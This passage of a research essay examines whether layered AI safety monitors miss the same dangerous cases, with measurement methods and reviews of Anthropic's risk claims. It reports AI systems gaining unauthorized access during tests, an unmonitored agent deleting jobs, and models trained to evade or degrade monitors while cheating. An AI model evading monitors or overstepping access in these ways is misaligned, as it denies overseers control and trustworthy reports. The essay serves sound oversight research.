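| DeepSeek judge and another judge | 0.40 to 0.50 | 1.26 to 1.34 |
| Rules and one of the main judges | −0.03 to 0.05 | 1.86 to 2.09 |
| Rules and DeepSeek judge | 0.06 | 1.83 |

Judges from different companies overlapped in their misses about as much as judges from the same company. The hand-written rules overlapped much less with any judge. When Yang repeated the test with fixed versions of the three Anthropic models, individual miss rates changed considerably, but the rules still overlapped less with the judges than the judges did with each other.

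The strict count matters because the OpenAI judge sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for review. If a review counts as a catch, this judge missed only 1.4% and overlapped least with the other judges. If it counts as a miss, the judge missed 9.8% and overlapped about as much as the rest. The right count depends on whether someone is available to review the actions.

The judges' φ values look similar to those of Alotaibi and Ahmed's safeguards, and Yang treats them as a replication of results from the earlier version of that study. The similarity is hard to interpret because Alotaibi and Ahmed's values come from shared requests under separate attacks, while Yang's come from identical inputs. In both studies, some of the failures overlapped because some cases were hard for every safeguard or judge. Yang estimates that this accounts for 32% to 62% of the overlap among the judges, depending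 on how the calculation measures difficulty and counts reviews.

A correlation near zero does not establish that the rules and judges are independent. Yang ran a test to confirm that any dependence was small, and none of the four pairings of the rules with a main judge passed. Three of the pairings had too little data to pass even if their misses had been perfectly independent. All the actions also came from the project that built the rules. The rules and judges missed most of 558 risky code snippets from another team, and there the rules were only about halfway between complete overlap with the judges and independence from them. They still overlapped with the judges less than the judges did with one another.

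A gate can also be independent without being very useful. On actions involving cloud services, user permissions and automated software builds, the rules missed 53% of the dangerous ones. Suppose a developer has a judge that misses 10%. Adding these rules would leave a joint miss rate of 5.3%, even if their misses were fully independent of the judge's. Adding a second judge that also misses 10%, and whose misses correlate with the first's at a φ of 0.43, would leave 4.9%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) makes the same point about AI overseers in general, noting that a more diverse overseer may make errors that are less correlated but more frequent.

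Across all the dangerous actions, the rules added more than another judge did. For each of the four possible sets of three judges, Yang counted the actions that all three missed but an additional gate caught. By the strict count, the rules caught a total of 86 across the four sets, and the remaining judge caught 22. But improving the rules did not necessarily improve the stack. An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rules' own misses by 20%, but the judges had already caught every dangerous action that it added.

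These results could change if someone were trying to get past the gates, because rules that look for fixed patterns may be easy to avoid once an attacker knows them. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the likelihood filter blocked every prompt from one type of attack and none from another.

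## How to measure whether monitors fail together

Software engineers found decades ago that separately written programs fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent, mainly because some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle correctly. Some dangerous cases are also harder to detect than others, so a developer has to measure whether monitors fail together, even if different teams or methods produced them.

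### Programs that failed on the same inputs

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. The method relies on the versions failing on different inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with 27 programs written by students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. All the students worked from one specification, for an anti-missile program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with a reference program's.

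Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of tests. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed in the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two tests eight programs failed at once. One Irvine program failed in all 323 tests that one Virginia program failed. The Irvine program failed only 936 times, so we would expect 0.3 shared failures by chance.

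Many of the shared failures came from similar mistakes. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when precision is limited. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* of making inaccurate statements about it.

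Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected by chance. Combining three programs and using the majority's answer still reduced failures, from 387 for the average program to 131 for the average group. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once.

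### How hard cases link separate monitors

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why separate development isn't enough. They give each input x a number θ(x), the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. For monitors, θ(x) is the probability that a randomly chosen monitor misses the dangerous case x. Suppose that, for any particular case, one monitor's miss tells us nothing about another's. Then k monitors all miss case x with probability θ(x)ᵏ, and over all dangerous cases

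joint miss rate = average of θ(x)ᵏ.

The probability that two monitors both miss a case equals the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of θ, the probability that a monitor misses a given case. This variance is zero only if every case is equally hard, so in practice separately developed monitors will nearly always fail together at a rate higher than the product of their miss rates.

Suppose 90% of cases are easier and 10% are harder, and each monitor misses 2% of the easier cases and 82% of the harder ones. Each monitor then misses 10% of all cases.

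| Number of monitors | Joint miss rate if misses were independent | Joint miss rate with hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 3.7% |

After the second monitor, nearly all the remaining misses are hard cases, and each further monitor catches only 18% of them. The phi coefficient between any two monitors' misses is 0.64, although the monitors share only the difficulty of the cases. This is close to the 0.62 that Alotaibi and Ahmed measured between repeated attacks on a model with no safeguards.

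### Why different methods can do better

In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989), each development method has its own difficulty function. For one monitor from method A and one from method B,

joint miss rate = average of θ_A(x) × θ_B(x).

This equals the product of the two miss rates plus the covariance of the difficulty functions. The covariance can be negative if cases that are hard for one method are easy for the other. In the example, suppose method B also misses 82% of a hard tenth of cases, but a different tenth from method A. The pair then misses only 0.36% of all cases, which is better than the 1% expected from independent monitors.

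That much separation is probably rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that the correlation between difficulty functions was positive in Knight and Leveson's data and negative in another experiment, though it describes the negative case as rather contrived. Methods can still complement each other when the correlation is positive, because a mixed pair never misses more than the average of an A–A pair and a B–B pair. However, if method B is much less accurate than method A, the mixed pair can be worse than two monitors from method A.

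Reliability engineers often use a simpler measure called the beta factor (β), the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. In the basic model, a common cause disables every component at once, and all other failures are independent. If two monitors each miss 10% of cases and β is 0.2, a common cause makes both miss the same 2% of cases. Each monitor misses another 8% independently, so both miss a further 0.64% (0.08²) by coincidence. The joint miss rate is therefore about 2.6%.

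Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describes the model as widely used but warns that β is hard to determine without enough data. The model can also give the wrong joint miss rate for larger stacks of monitors. In the example with hard cases, a β of two thirds gives the correct rate of 6.8% for two monitors. For five, it gives 6.7% when the correct rate is 3.7%, because in the model a common cause always makes every monitor fail.

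A developer needs data to estimate the joint miss rate of a particular stack with any of these models. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that the level of dependence "cannot simply be assumed, but must be measured." The following steps are one way to measure it.

### Step 1: Fix the thresholds and define a miss

The developer should set each monitor's threshold using harmless cases, so that the whole stack stays within an acceptable false-alarm rate, and then keep the thresholds fixed. Adjusting them after seeing which dangerous cases the stack misses would make it look better than it is.

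Researchers also have to define a miss before they measure whether monitors fail together. In Yang's test of gates for AI agents' actions, five conclusions reversed depending on whether sending an action to a person counted as a catch.

If a monitor runs on an outside company's model, the developer should record which version produced each score. Yang asked for one version of Claude Opus, but a different one answered 50 of the 112 batches of requests.

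### Step 2: Score every monitor on the same labeled cases

The results should go in a table with one row for each dangerous case and one column for each monitor, showing which monitors missed which cases. Every monitor has to score every case, even if it would normally run in a cascade and receive only the cases an earlier monitor flagged. A second table should record false alarms on harmless cases.

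The test cases should not overlap with the monitors' training data. Training two monitors on the same examples can also make their errors more similar. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* measured this with probes that use activations from 15 open models to judge whether claims are true. Training the two probes on separate halves of the data lowered the correlation between their errors by 0.043 for one type of probe and made almost no difference for another.

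Label errors can look like shared failures. Suppose 20 of 1,000 cases labeled dangerous are actually harmless, and two monitors correctly let all 20 through. Each monitor also misses 5% of the 980 truly dangerous cases, independently of the other. Both monitors miss about 2 of the same dangerous cases, but the 20 mislabeled cases raise the count of joint misses to about 22 and φ from 0 to 0.28. There are usually few joint misses, so people can check all of them by hand. They should also check a sample of the other cases, since correcting only the joint misses would bias the comparison.

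The opposite error is harder to find. If the labeling model has the same blind spot as the monitors, it will label some dangerous cases harmless, and the test will omit them.

If monitors judge whether claims are true, researchers can find some of their shared errors without labels. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* uses pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two monitors accept both claims, they share an error. This gives only a lower bound, because it misses shared errors where either monitor accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. Depending on the dataset, the method found between 5% and 77% of the false claims that both probes accepted.

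### Step 3: Report the joint miss rate with an interval

In Yang's test, the hand-written rules and the Sonnet judge missed the same 10 of 560 dangerous actions, a joint miss rate of 1.8%. The exact 95% confidence interval is about 0.9% to 3.3%, so even 560 cases leave considerable uncertainty.

Finding no joint misses may also be weak evidence that monitors rarely fail together. If the true joint miss rate is r, the probability of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. With 300 cases and a rate of 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Zero joint misses in 300 cases therefore rules out only rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. Yang's rules and judges had no joint misses on one set of 129 dangerous actions, which rules out only rates above about 2.3% at the same confidence level.

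| Joint miss rate to rule out | Dangerous cases needed, with no joint misses |
|---|---|
| Above 1% | About 300 |
| Above 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| Above 0.001% | About 300,000 |

Multiplying the miss rates of five monitors that each miss 10% of dangerous cases gives 0.001%, but supporting that figure would require about 300,000 dangerous cases. Butler and Finelli argue similarly in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming software failures are independent when failure rates must be extremely low. The 300,000 figure also assumes that each case is separate evidence. Ten rewordings of each of 30 requests provide less evidence than 300 unrelated cases, so the developer should calculate the confidence interval by resampling whole requests rather than individual prompts.

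The correlation between two monitors' scores over all cases can be near zero even when they miss the same dangerous cases. Suppose a test has 9,900 harmless cases and 100 dangerous ones. The two monitors give unrelated scores to the harmless cases, but both rank the same 90 dangerous cases near the top and miss the other 10. The rank correlation over all cases is about 0.03, yet the second monitor catches nothing that the first misses.

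Unequal miss rates also limit φ among dangerous cases. If p₁ is the lower miss rate and p₂ the higher, the largest possible value is

φ_max = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))).

When sending an action for review counted as a catch, Yang's OpenAI judge missed 8 actions and the Haiku judge missed 59. Haiku missed 6 of the OpenAI judge's 8, so it was a poor backup, but φ, the correlation between their misses, was only 0.25. With such unequal miss counts, φ could not exceed 0.35. Dividing φ by that maximum gives 0.72, which reflects the overlap much better.

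### Step 4: Compare it with what difficulty predicts

Multiplying the overall miss rates assumes that all cases are equally hard. A better prediction divides the dangerous cases into groups of similar difficulty and assumes that the monitors are independent within each group:

predicted joint misses = sum over groups of (misses by A × misses by B / cases in the group).

In the earlier example, each monitor would miss 18 of the 900 easier dangerous cases and 82 of the 100 hard ones. If their misses are independent within each group, both monitors should miss the same case about 0.4 times among the easier cases and 67.2 times among the hard ones, or about 68 times in total. The prediction would be only 10 if the developer ignored difficulty. Finding 68 joint misses would therefore give no reason to suspect a shared mechanism, but finding 80 would.

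*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tests whether programs fail on the same tests more often than chance would produce. It holds each program's number of failures fixed and assumes that the failures fall on random tests. If two monitors each miss 30 of 300 cases, the expected overlap is 3, with a standard deviation of about 1.6, so eight shared misses would be more than three standard deviations above the expected number. Because tests vary in difficulty, the paper analyzes unusual edge cases separately from ordinary ones.

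The difficulty of a case is hard to measure separately from the mechanism the monitors share. A common measure is the number of monitors outside the pair that miss the case. Yang's estimate of how much difficulty explains fell from 54% to 32% when this count included the hand-written rules as well as the two remaining judges, probably because cases that are hard for rules are not necessarily hard for judges.

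In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the probability θ that a program fails on a given input also depends on who or what produces the programs. If every monitor relies on the same cue, a case without that cue will look difficult, and the calculation will attribute their shared blind spot to difficulty. Measuring difficulty independently of the monitors, such as by how often an attack succeeds on the unprotected model, avoids this problem.

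### Step 5: Test what each monitor adds

The developer can remove one monitor at a time and count the dangerous cases that only that monitor catches. For a pair, the share of the better monitor's misses that the other one catches is

1 − joint miss rate / lower individual miss rate.

In the example with hard cases, this is 1 − 6.8/10, or 32%. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, the share averaged 39% or 43% for pairs of probes, depending on the type of probe.

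A monitor's own miss rate poorly predicts how much it will add to other monitors. Yang tested a blocklist of 50 patterns that missed 86% of dangerous actions on its own. Across the four sets of three judges, the blocklist still caught a total of nine actions that all three judges had missed, compared with 22 for a fourth judge.

Even a monitor that flags at random will catch some cases, so a fair comparison keeps the total false-alarm rate the same with and without the new monitor. If lowering an existing monitor's threshold would catch as many extra cases at that rate, the new monitor isn't worth adding.

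A developer can also test the scores directly by fitting a model that predicts danger from the existing monitors' scores, adding the new monitor's score, and checking on separate data whether the predictions improve. The partial correlations that separate error probes from output confidence use the same principle. The most relevant result is the share of dangerous cases caught at the stack's actual false-alarm rate, because an improvement in AUROC may come from thresholds that nobody would use.

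### Step 6: Remove a suspected shared direction

If two probes seem to rely on the same cue, the developer can remove it from the activations and see which ones fail. The first task is to estimate the cue's direction from examples that differ in the cue but not in the behavior. If u is that direction, scaled to length 1, then removing it from an activation vector x gives

x′ = x − (x · u)u.

In the earlier example with three-entry activations, the deception and sandbagging probes both gave a weight of 3 to an entry that tracks instructions to misbehave. A deceptive case with such instructions scores 10 on the deception probe, but only 1 when that entry is removed. The sandbagging probe's score for a sandbagging case drops in the same way. If removing a direction makes both probes miss cases they previously caught, they were relying on the same cue. If only one probe starts missing cases,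 that direction isn't what links them.

This test can miss a shared cue. Removing the unit direction u from the activations x changes a linear probe's score by −(w · u)(x · u), so the score can't change if the probe's weights w are at right angles to u. The probe may still detect the cue through another direction that varies with it. Retraining both probes on the edited activations is a useful check. If they recover their accuracy, the edited activations still contain enough information to detect the behavior, possibly including traces of the cue.

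Removal can also damage unrelated information. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem using sentences with four known properties: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. It used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Most features appeared to respond to a single property, but changing one feature generally affected several. Each property was also spread over many features, so removing one direction might leave much of a cue in place. The experiments used two small models and changed features rather than removing directions, but the same problems could affect this test.

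The developer therefore needs a control, such as removing a direction for an unrelated property that varies about as much. If removing that direction also makes both probes fail, the damage is probably general.

The estimated direction can also be wrong. In Mueller and colleagues' tests, most methods became worse at isolating a property once its correlation with another property in the training data exceeded 0.5.

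Editing stored activations affects only the probes that read them. To compare a probe with output confidence or a text classifier, the developer has to remove the direction while the model runs, which may also change the model's behavior. If the model stops deceiving, a monitor that no longer flags it is working correctly, so someone has to label the new outputs before counting misses.

### Step 7: Repeat the test on data from another source

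The hard cases in one dataset may reflect how its creators wrote it. A second dataset should come from different people or a different process, and the thresholds should stay the same.

Yang withdrew a conclusion after such a test. On one set of actions, the rules and a judge had significantly fewer joint misses than two judges in all 12 comparisons. On another set, which involved cloud services and similar systems, the rules and a judge did better in only one of 12, because the rules missed more than half of the dangerous actions. A developer could not have foreseen this from the low correlation on the first set.

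### Do more capable models make more similar mistakes?

Many monitors are language models themselves, or probes on them, so it matters whether different models fail on the same questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a metric for this called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

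Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same answer if each samples one from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. For example, two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right would agree by chance on 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or 65.3%. If they actually agree on 74%, CAPA is 0.25.

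An older metric, error consistency, counts two different wrong answers as agreement, but CAPA doesn't. Monitors that either flag or miss a dangerous case can be wrong in only one way, so the two metrics give the same value for them. That value also equals φ if the monitors have the same miss rate.

Goel and colleagues found that CAPA rose as models became more capable, and they warn that AI overseers may increasingly share blind spots with the models they check. But CAPA doesn't account for differences in difficulty between questions, which could produce a similar trend. Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of the easier cases and 82% of the hardest 10%, with independent misses within each group. Their φ is 0.18 and their joint miss rate is 10.3%. If each monitor's miss rate on the easier cases falls to 2% and nothing else changes, φ rises to 0.64 even though the pair is now safer, with a joint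 miss rate of 6.8%.

Another limitation of CAPA is that it assumes errors are spread evenly, when models may choose one wrong option more often than the others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that this assumption makes CAPA higher than a similar chance-corrected measure. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

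Other results from 2026 also show strong overlap, but not always between the best models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model. Between human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared ten models' deviations on 62 tasks and found a correlation of only 0.12 between the two best models, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. With so few tasks, the 95% interval for the best pair is wide, from about −0.13 to 0.36. Even the top of that range is far below 0.90, but one pair isn't enough to overturn the general trend.

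Reading internal states doesn't necessarily make errors more independent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* compared probes with the models' own answers, setting each answer threshold to accept as many claims as the probe did. Two probes both accepted a false claim 9.1% of the time, and two answers did so 13.3% of the time. The probes did better because they were more accurate, even though their errors were slightly more correlated than the answers' errors (0.28 versus 0.25). Label errors probably don't explain this difference in correlation, since it was largest on the dataset with the cleanest labels.

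Choosing models from different families didn't help much either. For the same type of probe, it lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For another type of probe, the correlation also fell, but this share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

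## What a claim of defense in depth can rest on

Several AI developers say they rely on defense in depth, but a list of layers doesn't show how often those layers fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) reports that OpenAI includes defense in depth among the core principles of its safety work, and that Google DeepMind appeals to it when describing protection against misuse. Dung and Mai justify layering by citing the International AI Safety Report 2025, which concludes that no method yet reliably prevents even plainly unsafe outputs.

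### How Anthropic argues from its layers

Part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses whether a model with powerful access inside an organization might abuse that access, for example by altering the results of safety research. The layers of defense include automated monitors that review transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) after it has acted, classifiers that block actions, sandboxes (isolated environments for running a model), reviews of proposed code changes, and security for the model's weights. Anthropic listed similar layers in an earlier report, along with informal monitoring by staff who use the models in their daily work.

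The August report rests on eight main claims, which use words such as "likely" and "very unlikely". None is a measured rate at which the layers miss the same behavior. The claim closest to defense in depth is that Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from most reversible threats inside the company. The argument is that a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, would probably have to make several attempts, that many of these would happen where Anthropic monitors activity, that the monitors would catch at least one, and that staff would then respond in time.

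Repeated attempts by a misaligned model help a developer in the same way as additional monitors, by giving another chance of detection, but both help less when misses are correlated. Suppose the monitors miss half of all attempts. If the misses are independent, ten attempts in a row go unnoticed about 0.1% of the time. Now suppose a fifth of misaligned models act only where nobody is monitoring, and the monitors miss 37.5% of attempts by the rest. The monitors still miss half of all attempts, but ten in a row now go unnoticed 20% of the time.

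Anthropic has had gaps of this kind. In July 2026, it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Its monitoring sampled only 0.2% of activity in the setting where this happened. At that rate, monitors would have a 2% chance of reading at least one of ten separate attempts. The tests also ran without the safeguards against cyber misuse that come with Anthropic's released models, so two layers of defense were largely missing from the same setting. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi doubts that monitors would catch at least one attempt, partly because Anthropic found these incidents only in a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI.

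Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes that review and a much larger one. The first review covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed another set of transcripts in which the model had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage searched for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%. In the second stage, Claude reviewed only those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

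As in any cascade, Claude couldn't recover what the first stage missed. Finding four known incidents is weak evidence of a low miss rate, both because a scan that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time and because Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

Sometimes a layer isn't running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters were off for these chats from May 2025 to April 2026. In another case, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Automated monitoring covered neither this agent nor the helper agents it started, one of which deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to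 confirm this.

A joint miss rate measured on monitored cases would reflect none of these gaps. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier models as agents.

### METR's review

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the argument on behalf of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version,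 they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight, so their review didn't test the monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. If the risk is low mainly because models have limited capabilities, keeping it low will depend more on the monitors as models become more capable.

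Anthropic's eight claims also share an assumption, stated in the first claim, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to evade oversight deliberately). Much of the evidence for the other claims is that Anthropic has not seen severe misalignment, which is reassuring only if a model couldn't hide it. As thezvi points out, Anthropic acknowledges that many of these claims would fail if the first were false. Together, the eight claims therefore provide less support than eight independent ones would.

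### Seven alignment techniques and seven ways to fail

In a paper published in conference proceedings in July 2026, Dung and Mai looked for weaknesses shared by different alignment techniques, methods for making AI systems behave as intended.

They compared seven techniques:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's outputs, and training rewards the kind they prefer.
- **AI feedback:** another model gives the ratings, following written principles.
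- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor.
- **Debate:** two models argue opposite sides of a question, and a person picks the winner.
- **Representation engineering:** developers find directions in the activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then use them to change the model's behavior.
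- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits a hard task into easier ones for AI helpers, and a new model learns from the combined result.

For each technique, Dung and Mai considered seven conditions that might make it fail. Developers might be unwilling to accept its drawbacks, including weaker performance. AI might become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps. Models might learn early in training to pretend to be aligned, or several models might collude. Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, might make a model misbehave much more broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Judging an answer might be nearly as hard as producing it. Finally, good behavior in training might not carry over to new situations.

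In the table, "yes" means that the technique is vulnerable to the condition.

| Technique | Cost | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to judge | Poor carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
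| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have the same six weaknesses, and human feedback has five of them. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to the standard training process all three use. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. The only weakness they clearly share is that good behavior might not carry over to new situations, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them.

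Dung and Mai reached these ratings by reasoning from how each technique works and from earlier research, rather than by measurement. For example, they rated human feedback as vulnerable to extreme capabilities because people can't rate answers accurately once a model's abilities far exceed their own. Some ratings are doubtful. The table rates iterated amplification as not vulnerable to early deception or collusion, but Dung and Mai write in the text that it may be prone to both. They call the analysis exploratory, and it doesn't cover monitoring.

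Two techniques can also share a weakness without always failing together, just as two monitors need not miss all the same hard cases. To estimate how often the techniques would fail together, researchers would need to know how often each condition occurs and how often both techniques fail in it.

### Many weak layers or one strong argument

Correlated layers can still be worth having, because another monitor helps whenever it catches something the others miss. The added monitor may also need very little computation, like the probe in Anthropic's cascade. Even a layer that rarely stops an attack may slow the attacker down or warn the developer of the attack.

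Each new monitor takes more computation and can add false alarms. Layers can also interfere with one another, as they did in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack.

Critics of layering worry more about false assurance. More layers create more interactions to check, so a mistake in the overall safety argument is easier to overlook. A capable enough attacker may also get past many weak layers with little extra effort. For example, a state-backed hacker who knows of a software flaw that defenders haven't found might bypass any number of consumer firewalls and antivirus programs. On this view, a developer should concentrate on one strong protection, supported by an argument simple enough for others to check every step.

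Such arguments are hard to find, and even a good one may contain a mistake. Suppose that, according to an argument, the chance of a catastrophe is one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and if it is, the chance of a catastrophe is 10%. The overall chance is then about 0.1%, a thousand times higher than one in a million. A second layer that doesn't depend on the same argument would reduce that overall chance. Dung and Mai add that even a mathematical guarantee of safety may allow some catastrophes, because its definition of safety may be too narrow.

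The two approaches conflict only when resources are limited. Safety engineers often add a backup to a strong barrier because no barrier is perfect. But if a developer has limited staff time or can tolerate only so many false alarms, a weak new layer may take resources away from a better one. Comparing the two stacks at the same false-alarm rate, rather than counting their layers, would show which catches more.

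### Adversaries that look for a common gap

Measured correlations between failures may be of little use if an attacker can choose which failures to cause. In an interview with Foom, an online magazine, Dung said there had been little systematic thinking about what defense in depth requires. One reader of the article objected that studying correlated failures doesn't help against an intelligent adversary, who can cause failures that wouldn't normally coincide to happen together. The article's author agreed that the criticism was valid.

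The objection is strong against tests that use a fixed set of cases. Two monitors might never miss the same case in such a test and still share a gap that none of the cases exposed, and an attacker needs to find only one such gap.

The joint miss rate still affects how hard an attack is. Suppose two monitors jointly miss 0.1% of attempts. An attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one past both. If the monitors' misses overlap more and the joint miss rate is 1%, the attacker needs only 100 attempts for the same chance. Each failed attempt also gives the developer an opportunity to notice the attacker and suspend the account.

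Real attackers learn from their failures, so they may need far fewer attempts than this calculation suggests. A developer can account for some of this by letting red-teamers attack the assembled stack, as Anthropic did with its cascade. The results still depend on how skilled the red-teamers are and how long they try. A misaligned model trying to evade its own monitors might get fewer attempts than an outside attacker but know more about how the monitors work.

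### Training can make monitors fail together

Training can produce the same effect without any adversary. If a developer penalizes a model whenever a monitor flags it, training favors misbehavior that the monitor misses. As a precaution, the developer can keep a second monitor out of training and use it to check the result. This works only if training against the first monitor doesn't weaken the second.

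In July 2026, researchers tested this on an open model with 8 billion parameters. The model wrote code in an environment where it could earn rewards by cheating, and training penalized it if a chosen monitor flagged its work as suspicious. Some monitors were language models and others were linear probes. The researchers also tracked the monitors they held out of training.

They distinguished between evading a monitor and degrading it. Suppose a monitor gives cheating code a suspicion score of 0.9 before training and 0.5 afterwards, while its score for honest code falls from 0.4 to 0.1. If the monitor flags scores above 0.7, the model now evades it. But cheating still scores higher than honest code, so lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch the cheating without flagging honest code. If both kinds of code scored 0.5 after training, the monitor would be degraded, and no threshold could separate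 them.

Both effects sometimes spread to held-out monitors. Training against a probe degraded the language-model monitors, and training against the weaker language models degraded the probes. In one run, the AUROC of a strong held-out monitor fell from 0.996 to 0.810 because honest code had also begun to look suspicious. But training against a strong language model made most of the other monitors better at detecting cheating.

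The probes read activations from an unchanged copy of the original model, so they got worse because the trained model wrote different text. A probe on the trained model's own activations might also be affected by changes in how that model represents cheating.

The experiment used one model, one coding environment and only a few dozen training runs, and many of the estimates were very uncertain. The model also rarely fooled the strongest monitors. The results show that keeping a monitor out of training doesn't guarantee it will still work, but they are too limited to predict which pairs of monitors will weaken together.

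A joint miss rate measured before training may therefore be wrong afterwards, so the developer has to measure it again. Checking the held-out monitor several times during training could reveal a decline early. But if the developer keeps choosing versions of the model that do well on this monitor, the monitor is no longer really held out.

### What a supportable claim would state

A developer that has measured how often its layers fail together can make a narrower claim than "our layers are independent". The table gives an invented example for a probe and a separate classifier.

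| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 dangerous requests by people who knew how both monitors work |
| Thresholds | Together, the monitors flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations |
| Joint miss rate | Both monitors missed 12 requests, or 1.2% (95% interval: 0.6% to 2.1%) |
| Coverage | Both monitors run on 95% of conversations |
| Activations | Only the probe reads the protected model's activations |
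| Training labels | One language model labeled the training data for both monitors |
| Base model | The classifier and the protected model started from the same pretrained model |
| Version | The results apply to one version of the protected model |

Coverage can matter more than the joint miss rate. If dangerous requests are spread evenly over all conversations, this system misses the 5% that neither monitor checks and 1.2% of the rest, about 6.1% in total. Perfect monitors with the same coverage would still miss 5%.

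Listing what the monitors have in common helps other people look for gaps that the test cases missed. In this example, the labeling model may have marked some dangerous requests as harmless, and both monitors could then have learned to let them through. The developer could check by having people label a sample of the requests marked as harmless. The developer could also test whether requests that mislead the protected model also mislead the classifier, since the two share a base model.

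A developer that hasn't measured how often two monitors miss the same conversations can still claim that their combined miss rate is no higher than the better monitor's. This holds as long as both monitors score the same unchanged conversations and a flag from either one is enough to stop a response.
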